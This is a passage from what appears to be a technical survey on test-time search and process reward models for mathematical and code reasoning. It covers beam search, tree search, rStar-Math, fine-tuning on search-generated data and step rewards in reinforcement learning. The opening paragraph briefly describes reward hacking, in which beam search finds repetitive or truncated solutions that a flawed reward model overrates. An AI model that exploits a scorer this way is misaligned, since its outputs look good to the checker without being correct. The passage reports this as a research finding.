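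The decline on easy problems looks like reward hacking. Beam search found some solutions that ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others that were only one or two steps long, and both kinds had high PRM scores. On an easy problem, the policy model would probably have found the right answer anyway, so a stronger search can improve little and is more likely to find solutions that the PRM scores too highly.

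By a rough calculation, beam search optimizes the score much harder than best-of-N. The KL divergence from the policy model's ordinary output is 4.5 nats for best-of-256. For a wide beam that keeps the top quarter of its candidates, it grows by about $\log 4 = 1.4$ nats per round, or about 14 over ten steps. Beam search can therefore reach rare, overrated solutions that best-of-N would almost never sample with the same compute. This may also contribute to lookahead search's poor results, though the extra compute it uses could explain them too.

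### Choosing the method by difficulty

Since no single method was always best, Snell and colleagues chose the best one for each difficulty group, a strategy they call compute-optimal scaling. They used half of the test problems to choose the methods and the other half to measure performance. With 16 samples per problem, the strategy nearly matched best-of-N with 64 samples.

Measuring difficulty this way requires an answer key. Grouping problems by average PRM score worked almost as well, although some of the benefit disappeared at larger budgets. But this estimate also used 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest search budget, and the fourfold saving doesn't count that compute. A practical version would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

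The researchers also asked whether a developer should spend computation on search or on a larger policy model. Training a model costs about 6 operations per parameter per training token, and running it costs about 2 per parameter per generated token. A model with $m$ times the parameters, trained on the same data, multiplies both costs. For the same total, the small model can multiply its computation per answer by

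$$m + \frac{3(m-1)}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{tokens generated in use}}{\text{tokens used in training}}.$$

The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters as the small one. If developers use a model little after training it ($R = 0.16$), the small model can generate about 258 samples per question with the same total compute as the larger one. That number falls to 63 at $R = 0.79$ and 16 at $R = 22$.

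The small model with search generally did better on easy and medium problems and when $R$ was low. The larger model was usually better on hard problems or when $R$ was high. The larger model wrote only one solution per problem, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with a few samples.

### The best method also depends on the models

Snell and colleagues used one policy model and a PRM trained for it. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses MATH-500 and AIME 2024 to test policy models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven public PRMs, most of them trained on other models' solutions.

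The results of search depended heavily on the PRM. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy model, search guided by the Qwen or Skywork PRMs improved steadily as the budget grew. Search guided by the Math-Shepherd or RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting, and those PRMs were usually better used for best-of-N. A PRM that misjudges unfamiliar solutions does more harm when it chooses every step than when it only ranks finished solutions. Search accuracy rose with the PRM's ability to find errors, which had made little difference to best-of-8 in the Qwen team's comparisons.

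Liu, Gao and colleagues also replaced the five equal difficulty groups with fixed thresholds, because most of MATH-500 is easy for a strong model. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, solved 76% of the problems in more than 80% of its attempts. Under the new thresholds, a problem was easy if the policy model solved it in at least half of its attempts, and hard if it succeeded in fewer than a tenth.

| Policy model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
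|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Small models need help at each step and gain more from search than large ones, which can usually finish a solution by themselves. On MATH-500, the best method raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 26.0% to 66.2%, compared with 39.0% for majority voting. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 83.8% to 91.8%, compared with 87.2% for majority voting.

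The result in the title holds on one benchmark. With a budget of 512, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4% with a single attempt, a difference of four problems. On AIME 2024, the small model solved 3 of 30 problems and the large one solved 7. All seven PRMs were also larger than the 1-billion-parameter model, so its scores depended on a larger model. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) similarly reports that a PRM brought Qwen2.5-3B close to Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets.

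Training a small model to reason at length worked better than adding search to a model without that training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on AIME 2024 when a 72-billion-parameter PRM guided its search. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.4% and 63.3% without search.

Searches with the same number of samples can also use different amounts of compute. With one RLHFlow PRM, the policy model generated nearly twice as many tokens as with the other at the same nominal budget. The solutions used to train that PRM averaged 333 tokens, against 237 for the other, so it probably learned to favour longer steps.

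### Tree search against plain sampling

Chen and colleagues obtained the clearest result in favour of search. On mathematics problems from MATH-500 and PRM800K, they compared best-of-N and beam search with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which can return to branches it set aside earlier. At equal generation budgets, MCTS was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N was more accurate at short limits, and MCTS overtook it only at longer ones. A tree search needs scores before it can continue, while best-of-N can generate all its solutions at once.

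Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave every method the same number of output tokens: 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 per problem. They tested ordinary MCTS and their own version, BG-MCTS, which tracks the share of the budget left,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{token budget}}.$$

BG-MCTS multiplies the incentive to explore new branches by $\rho$ and adds a bonus for longer partial solutions that grows with $1-\rho$. It therefore explores broadly at first and concentrates on finishing a few solutions as the tokens run out. Ordinary MCTS may keep opening branches that it doesn't have enough tokens left to complete. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three budgets, with GenPRM-7B scoring the solutions for every method.

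| Policy model | Problems | Repeated sampling | MCTS | BG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500, hardest level | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, hardest level | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500, hardest level | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

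BG-MCTS led in all six rows, but by at most four points. Ordinary MCTS did worse than repeated sampling in five of them, so the benefit comes from managing the budget rather than from using a tree. The token count also leaves out the reward model's computation. Tree search needs a score at every step, while repeated sampling needs only one per finished solution, so the lead might disappear if the budget included that computation.

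Better scores would probably help search more than a better search rule. GenPRM's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, which is enough to drop a bad branch but not to rank the good ones. In a separate test on 120 physics questions, Miyamoto and colleagues replaced the PRM with five rollouts from each partial solution, checked against the known answer. Ordinary MCTS then beat repeated sampling by 23.7% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 32.6% to 24.0% with Qwen3-32B. This method only works on questions with known answers, but the results show how much search can gain from reliable scores.

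Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) report the most thorough negative result in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9%, majority voting 71.4% and MCTS 71.2%. The differences between best-of-8 and the two tree searches were not statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more tokens, so they would have compared worse at equal compute. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so there was room for improvement.

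Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM's unreliable scoring of unfinished solutions. The correlation between a score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Earlier scores are bound to be somewhat less predictive, because the policy model can still go wrong after a good start, which even a perfect PRM could not predict. But a search that always took the highest-scoring candidate did no better with 20 candidates per step than with 6 (71.2% against 71.6%). This may be partly because the PRM learned to recognise correct steps, so it has little basis for preferring one that leads to the answer over one that leads nowhere.

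These results conflict less than they seem to, because search helps most when the policy model is weak for the task, the PRM suits that model's style and the budget is small or well managed. Cinquin and colleagues tested a strong policy model, a specialised mathematical one that was already right on most problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) offers only indirect evidence, because its beams were ranked by token probability without a reward model. It reports that wider beams brought no gain or lowered accuracy for eight large models.

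### Scoring plans and their execution separately

A step can fail because the idea is wrong or because the calculation is wrong. Ordinary beam search discards the step in either case, so it loses good ideas to arithmetic errors. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2026) splits each step into a plan, such as "find how many rolls are left to pack", and its execution, "90 − 40 = 50". The policy model first generates several plans, and a reward model selects the best ones. The policy model then generates several executions of those plans, which the reward model also scores.

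Suppose the policy model gets the plan right 30% of the time and executes a good plan correctly 30% of the time. If it writes eight complete steps, the chance that at least one has both right is 53%. If it instead writes eight plans and then eight executions of the best plan, it generates the same amount of text, and the chance rises to 89%, assuming perfect scores.

The method, called DREAM, also adjusts the number of samples. It stops sampling when enough candidates score above one threshold, and draws more if none reaches a lower threshold. Sampling stopped early on about 80% of steps in GSM8K problems, compared with about 5% in MATH, where nearly every step is hard.

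On 40 competition problems from AMC 2023, DREAM with Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% using about 23,500 tokens per problem. It solved 50% without the adjustable budget, and majority voting solved 30%, both with slightly fewer tokens. These token counts exclude the computation used by the reward model, which had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the policy model. On MATH-500, the version without the adjustable budget solved 72.6% with this reward model and 65.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one, while majority voting solved 51.4%. DREAM also generally beat ordinary beam search with the same reward model, which is a fairer test of separating plans from execution than the comparison with majority voting.

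### From mathematics to code

Chen and colleagues trained two PRMs from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics and one on programming. They used each to choose among eight programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is best-of-N selection rather than step-by-step search.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
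| MBPP+ | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 49.0% | 50.7% | 54.2% | 52.3% |

Across three policy models and these four benchmarks, the mathematics PRM did better in eight of twelve comparisons, the code PRM did better in two, and two were ties. The researchers take this as evidence that the PRM learned general patterns of reasoning. However, Qwen2.5-72B had already learned a great deal about programming before it became a reward model, which may explain much of the result. The labels also differed, since the mathematics data included human judgements from PRM800K, whereas a language model labelled all of the code data.

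### Revising programs and choosing actions

The policy model can also revise a low-scoring solution instead of abandoning it. Snell and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to correct its earlier answers, and its accuracy rose over successive revisions. But about 38% of its correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so they used a reward model or majority voting to choose an answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last one.

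Programs are easier to revise because failed tests show what to fix. The code version of DREAM builds on CodeTree, in which each node of the tree is a complete program. After a failed test, the policy model proposes several repairs, a learned reward model ranks them, and the policy model writes several new programs for the best-ranked repair. Each program's score is the share of visible tests it passes. Sampling continues when scores are low and stops after a high score.

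This version was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the original CodeTree on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and about 1,000 tokens per problem. The two versions differ in both the ranking of repairs and the number of programs per repair, so the learned scores may account for only part of the gain. Reflexion, a simpler method that asks the model to reflect on its failed tests, did better with Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than about 1,000 tokens.

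Software agents carry out longer tasks by reading files, editing code and running tests. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), a PRM scores several possible actions at each point and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes beam search over actions, which keeps several sequences open at once. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) first writes a list of criteria for the software problem, then scores each proposed action against them, because running the full test suite after every edit would be impractical. Scoring an action before the agent takes it matters more here than in mathematics, because an agent that deletes a file or sends a message may be unable to undo it, whereas a search can discard a wrong line of algebra.

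## rStar-Math: expanding solution paths to make training data

A search guided by a reward model uses extra compute on every question. Developers can instead run the search once, on training problems, and fine-tune the policy model on the solutions it finds, so the model later needs less search or none. Training problems also come with known answers, so a rule-based checker can grade every finished solution, and the reward model only has to guide the unfinished ones.

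### Keeping the solutions that end correctly

The simplest way to make such data needs no reward model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next batch. This method reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger (73.0%).

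The loop is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $a$ is the answer that solution $\tau$ reaches and $a^*$ the known answer, the weights move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]\; \nabla \log \pi(\tau \mid p)\big],$$

which makes correct solutions more probable. Wrong solutions contribute nothing.

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a single round of this process, which they called "rejection-sampling fine-tuning". They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, discarded those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 43.0% to 49.1% for LLaMA-13B, but LLaMA-33B did not improve. LLaMA-33B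 got 88.7 of its 100 attempts right, compared with 53.3 for LLaMA-7B, but produced only 2.78 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 5.25. It did improve when trained on the smaller models' pooled solutions, so variety seems to matter more than the number of correct solutions.

Filtering by final answer keeps solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, which are common on hard problems. It also keeps lucky guesses, along with whatever reasoning came before them. A blind guess on a five-option question passes the filter a fifth of the time.

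The filter also yields nothing from problems that the policy model never solves. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to generate eight solutions to each of 100,000 problems, and only about 34,000 of the problems had at least one correct solution. Zelikman and colleagues tried to recover unsolved problems by showing the model the right answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and removing the hint before training. This often raised accuracy, but a model that has been shown the answer can write steps that end with it without justifying it.

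### Growing a tree of steps

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) addresses both gaps by branching at each step and recording how each branch turns out. The problem is the root of the tree, each node below it is one step, and a path from the root to a final answer is a complete solution. The search repeats four stages:

1. Select a path by starting at the root and moving to the most promising next step until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
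2. Expand the tree by sampling several possible next steps from the policy model.
3. Continue from one of them to a final answer, which completes a rollout.
4. Check the answer and pass the result back up, adding 1 to the total of every step on the path if it is right and subtracting 1 if it is wrong.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, select steps with a standard formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees):

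$$\text{UCT}(s) = \frac{q(s)}{N(s)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N(s)}}.$$

$q(s)$ is the total result for step $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of rollouts through it, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number through the step before it. The first term is the step's value, which is its average result so far. The second is a bonus, scaled by $c$, for steps the search has rarely tried.

In the bakery problem from earlier, a bakery makes 6 trays of 15 rolls, sells 40 loose and sells the rest in bags of 5 at 3 dollars a bag. The answer is 30 dollars. Suppose the policy model proposes two first steps, A (6 × 15 = 90 rolls) and B (15 ÷ 5 = 3 bags per tray). The search tries each new step once before using the formula, with $c = 2$. The outcomes are invented for this example.

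| Rollout | UCT of A | UCT of B | Path | Answer | Total and visits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new | new | A | 30 | A: 1 in 1 |
| 2 | – | new | B | 54 | B: −1 in 1 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | A; 90 − 40 = 50 rolls | 150 | A: 0 in 2 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 1.10 | A; 90 ÷ 5 = 18 bags | 30 | A: 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.35 | A; 18 bags; 40 ÷ 5 = 8 bags' worth sold loose | 30 | A: 2 in 4 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 1.54 | A; 18 bags; 18 × 3 = 54 dollars | 54 | A: 1 in 5 |
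| 7 | 1.40 | 1.68 | B; 6 × 3 = 18 bags | 30 | B: 0 in 2 |

In the seventh rollout the search returns to B, because the failure in the sixth lowered A's value while B's bonus kept growing.

The tree's values correctly distinguish the two steps tried after "18 bags". Working out the loose rolls has a value of 1, and multiplying by 3 straight away has a value of −1. But the correct step "90 − 40 = 50" also has a value of −1, because the only rollout through it left out the division by 5.

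### Code checks and pairs of steps

Guan and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia built search trees for 747,000 mathematics problems, most from public datasets and some written by GPT-4. They usually ran 16 rollouts per problem and sampled eight candidates for each step.

The policy model writes each step as a sentence followed by Python code that carries it out. The search runs this code along with the code from earlier steps and drops any candidate that fails to run. Since Python does the arithmetic, a slip such as 50 ÷ 5 = 12 is much less likely. A step with wrong reasoning can still pass, because code that multiplies 50 rolls by 3 dollars runs without error. In an example from *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), which also combines code with tree search, the model wrote 7 × 3³ instead of 7² × 3³, and every later step was wrong.

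The trees also supply training data for a PRM. Guan and colleagues used the step values to choose pairs of steps to train on, rather than training the PRM to reproduce the values. Values of 0.5 and 0.8 may differ only by chance, and a PRM that fits both learns the noise. At each branching point, they paired each of the two highest-valued steps that led to right answers with each of the two lowest-valued steps that led to wrong ones, giving four pairs. They trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and called the result a process preference model (PPM).

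Two steps from opposite ends of the range are more likely to be ranked correctly than to have exact values. Some pairs will still be wrong, such as the one the small tree above would produce, which prefers "90 ÷ 5 = 18" to "90 − 40 = 50" although both steps are sound.

### Four rounds of search and training

In each round, the latest models searched again for solutions to all the problems. For every solved problem, the researchers added the two correct solutions with the highest average step values to the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the new data and trained a new PPM of the same size. The last two columns give accuracy on MATH-500, where the original model scored 58.8%.

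| Round | Models that ran the search | All problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | New policy model alone | With search and new PPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236B) | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | Policy model from round 1 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | Policy model and PPM from round 2 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | Policy model and PPM from round 3 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

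The first round needed a much larger model to start the process and took about two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs. The second and third took three days each on 60 A100s, and the last took a week.

Better models account for only part of the rise in solved problems. In round four, problems still unsolved after 16 rollouts got 64 more, then up to 128, and the search also built extra trees. Rounds two and three are easier to compare because both used the standard 16 rollouts, and the share of MATH-level problems solved rose from 67.4% to 88.7% between them. The PPM first guided the search in round three, but the policy model had also improved.

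About 73,000 problems remained unsolved at the end. The researchers checked 20 of them and found that 19 had wrong reference answers, so further rounds would probably have gained little. The training also slightly lowered the policy model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of easy problems, from 91.6% to 89.7%.

### How much the reward model contributed

The clearest test kept the policy model from round one and changed only the PPM. The four successive PPMs raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 69.6% without search to 75.2%, 84.1%, 85.2% and 87.0%. Keeping the last PPM but switching to the round-four policy model added only 2.4 points more, so most of the test-time improvement came from the reward model.

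Training on pairs made a smaller difference. With the final policy model, a PRM trained on the raw values reached 88.2% and the PPM 89.4%, a gap of six problems, though the PPM was ahead on all seven benchmarks. An ORM reached 82.6%, but it chose among finished solutions, while the other two guided a tree search. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

To test the data itself, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on solutions from different sources.

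| Training solutions | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 solutions (NuminaMath-CoT) | 69.6% | 37.2% |
| Random correct solutions from the round-3 policy model | 72.4% | 41.0% |
| Correct solutions ranked highest by an ORM, from 32 samples | 73.4% | 44.7% |
| Solutions from the round-4 trees | 78.4% | 47.1% |

On MATH-500, ranking by the ORM added one point and tree search added five more. But tree search had a larger budget on hard problems, so we cannot credit all five extra points to the step scores. A cleaner test would repeat the search with the same budget and no PPM.

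### Three kinds of data from one tree

The scores in a tree can support different kinds of training. The bakery tree yields an example of each:

| Data | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 90 rolls; 18 bags; 8 bags' worth sold loose; 10 bags; 30 dollars | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Preferred and rejected steps | After "18 bags", prefer "40 ÷ 5 = 8" to "18 × 3 = 54" | Preference training |
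| Solution with step scores | 90 rolls (0.2); 18 bags (0.33); 54 dollars (−1) | Offline reinforcement learning |

Pairs can train the policy model directly, through a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $h$ be the problem and the steps so far, $s^+$ the preferred next step and $s^-$ the rejected one. The loss for a pair of steps is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(s^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(s^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^- \mid h)}\right).$$

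Training raises the probability of the preferred step relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and needs no reward model while it runs. Pairing steps avoids a problem with pairing whole solutions, where the rejected solution may contain several sound steps before its mistake and training can lower their probability too.

Liu and colleagues describe Step-DPO as using a stronger language model to identify good and bad steps. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) identifies them by comparing the values of two next steps that follow the same partial solution in a tree.

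*Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (2024) first fine-tunes on the highest-valued path in each tree, then applies DPO to pairs from the same trees. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B rose from 14.6% to 36.5% and Mistral-7B from 38.5% to 57.3%. Yuan and colleagues list the same 14.6% for LLaMA-2-7B before any fine-tuning, so some of its gain may come from the initial fine-tuning rather than from DPO.

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of scored solutions without sampling new ones. The change in value from one step to the next can serve as the reward. After "18 bags", working out the loose rolls raises the value from 0.33 to 1, while multiplying by 3 lowers it to −1. Failed solutions are useful because their correct early steps still earn credit. Liu and colleagues cite one method that uses a language model and a PRM to find the correct steps in failed solutions.

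Supervised fine-tuning data can also include failed attempts. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes turning a search tree into one long solution that includes failed branches, with sentences added to connect each branch to the successful path. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) combine selected wrong attempts, prompts to reflect and a correct solution. They include more wrong attempts for problems where errors are frequent and varied. Their method outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning on several mathematics benchmarks, especially on hard problems with long solutions.

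### When higher-scoring data trains a worse model

Selecting data by reward score assumes that higher-scoring solutions are better for training. Qian and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on the 34,000 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved. They compared four sets of solutions: the model's own, versions of those refined by GPT-5.2, solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, and those in the source dataset, NuminaMath. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scored them all.

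Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model that will be trained on it. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The accuracy columns show averages over five benchmarks after two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Training solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Plain fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
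| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| From NuminaMath | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| Model's own, refined by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| Model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7% | 37.1% |

With dynamic fine-tuning, the accuracy ranking is exactly the reverse of the reward score ranking. Qian and colleagues call this the Quality-Utility Paradox. They attribute it to style, because GPT-5.2 corrects the reasoning but also rewrites it in dense notation that is hard for the small model to imitate.

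In one problem about two people's ages, the small model set up a wrong equation, tried values one by one, and happened to reach the right answer, 25. GPT-5.2 corrected the equation and replaced the trials with a short argument about remainders. The model's own solutions trained it better, even though some contained the errors that step scores are meant to remove.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to separate correction from style by asking Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, to fix errors while keeping the small model's way of writing. These solutions had the lowest reward score of all, 1.37, but training on them gave the highest accuracy, 39.1%. GPT-5.2's versions, made with the same instructions, scored 1.81 and gave 38.2%. High-scoring data can therefore train a small model well, but the score did not indicate which data would.

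The result depends partly on the training method. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives it, so the model learns little from low-probability tokens. The method therefore favours the model's own solutions. With plain fine-tuning, training on solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch worked better than training on the model's own solutions for two of the four small models tested and worse for the other two. Refining was more consistently harmful. It hurt both models on which Qian and colleagues tested it, with both training methods.

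The study compares average scores across different authors. It does not test the more common practice of ranking several solutions from one model, where style varies less. In the rStar-Math comparison, that kind of ranking improved results slightly. Qian and colleagues also limit their claim to small models and mathematics. They note that earlier researchers found data from stronger models more useful when all the solutions shared a format.

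### Errors and lost variety over repeated rounds

rStar-Math improved in all four rounds, but other systems have been less steady. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, also trained a policy model and a PRM together on data from tree search. Their step values include progress as well as correctness. In a correct four-step solution the value rises by 0.25 at each step, while a wrong third step lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33. They compared two rounds of this with two rounds of filtering by final answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

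| Policy model | Before training | Answer filter, rounds 1 and 2 | Tree search, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.8% | 30.8%, 33.5% | 31.4%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 23.8%, 23.9% | 31.1%, 24.4% |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2% | 22.7%, 25.9% | 24.9%, 23.9% |

Mistral's score fell 6.7 points in its second round of tree search and ended below its starting point, although its scores on two other tests rose. LLaMA's gain is smaller than it looks, since it already scored 30.0% without training when its prompt included worked examples. The results may have been unstable because each round continued from the previous round's model. Both *STaR* and *rStar-Math* restart from the original model in every round, and Zelikman and colleagues say they did this in *STaR* to avoid overfitting.

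Restarting doesn't prevent a loss of variety, because the latest model still generates the data. Suppose a policy model uses two methods equally often, and the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. If the model learns to use each method as often as that method appears among its correct solutions, the second method's share falls to 33%, 20% and then 11% over three rounds. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, so the loss shows only on problems that need the second method. Keeping just the two highest-valued solutions per problem, as rStar-Math does, could speed up this loss.

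Few studies have directly measured how the diversity of solutions changes over many rounds of tree search. Guan and colleagues tracked accuracy and the share of problems solved, neither of which measures diversity well. The best recent evidence comes from a related kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model treats its own majority answer as correct. Liu and colleagues report that adding a reward for unusual solutions to this method prevented a collapse in diversity and raised both single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

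### Tree-built data since long reasoning models

For mathematics problems with known answers, tree search is no longer the obvious way to train a strong small model. rStar-Math's policy model scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and 26.7% on AIME 2024 without search, and 90.0% and 53.3% with a search over 64 solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size, did better without search, scoring 92.4% and 63.3%. It had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The comparison is not quite even, because rStar-Math used a larger model only in its first round of search.

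Deng and colleagues report that rejection sampling remains common. Developers still use tree search mostly when they want labelled steps or have few good examples. Zheng and colleagues list recent uses in code, translation and multimodal mathematics, and a medical system that uses tree search to expand about 8,000 human-curated examples. Liu and colleagues add hardware design, where a PRM and MCTS are used to build step-by-step solutions for fine-tuning.

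Liu and colleagues describe a more selective form of branching for software agents. A PRM finds the steps in a failed attempt that may have caused the failure, and the agent tries alternatives from those points. The alternatives that lead to success become preferred steps for DPO. This avoids growing a full tree when every action takes time, but it still needs a reliable test of success at the end, which a written proof does not provide.

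## Step rewards in reinforcement learning: PRIME, PURE and a matched-compute test

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the solutions that a filter keeps. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed solutions, by making them less likely, and it keeps sampling new solutions from the policy model as the model changes. For problems with known answers, a rule-based checker can supply the reward. But the checker gives only one reward, at the end of a solution that may run to thousands of tokens, so the training algorithm must solve the credit assignment problem of determining which tokens contributed to the success or failure.

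### One verdict for every token

A widely used algorithm treats all the tokens of a solution alike. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and compares the reward $R_i$ of each one with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

The result $A_i$ is the solution's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in the solution if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need to train a critic.

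Suppose the policy model writes four solutions to the bakery problem (6 trays of 15 rolls, 40 sold loose, the rest sold in bags of 5 at 3 dollars a bag). One is correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Solution | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rolls; 50 left; 10 bags; 30 dollars | 1 | 1.73 |
| 90 rolls; 50 left; 12 bags; 36 dollars | 0 | −0.58 |
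| 90 rolls; 50 left; 150 dollars | 0 | −0.58 |
| 80 rolls; 40 left; 8 bags; 24 dollars | 0 | −0.58 |

The second solution has two correct lines before its mistake, and they get the same penalty as the mistake. Comparing solutions partly corrects this. The line "90 rolls" appears in three solutions, and its advantages add up to 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58, so it becomes more likely. The line "12 bags" appears only in a failure and becomes less likely. GRPO can therefore distinguish good steps from bad ones if it sees enough solutions, and the question is whether step rewards can do it faster.

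If all four solutions had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the probability of this happening in a group of $G$ solutions is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With $G = 8$, that is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$ but 43% at $p = 0.9$. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. During training, the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy stopped improving.

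Groups that always fail are a harder problem, because more training on the same reward does not help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with a success rate of about 3.5%, learned it after about 40 updates without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Clay and colleagues found that a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, can teach behaviour that a model almost never produces at first. For their mathematics test, they built such a reward by hand, listing five intermediate results for a single competition problem. The test therefore shows what a very accurate PRM could do, but most real PRMs are less accurate.

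### The case for paying by the step

The best-known argument for step rewards is in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper, a reward given only at the end encourages solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, wastes samples, and leaves unclear which steps deserve credit. These problems get worse as solutions get longer.

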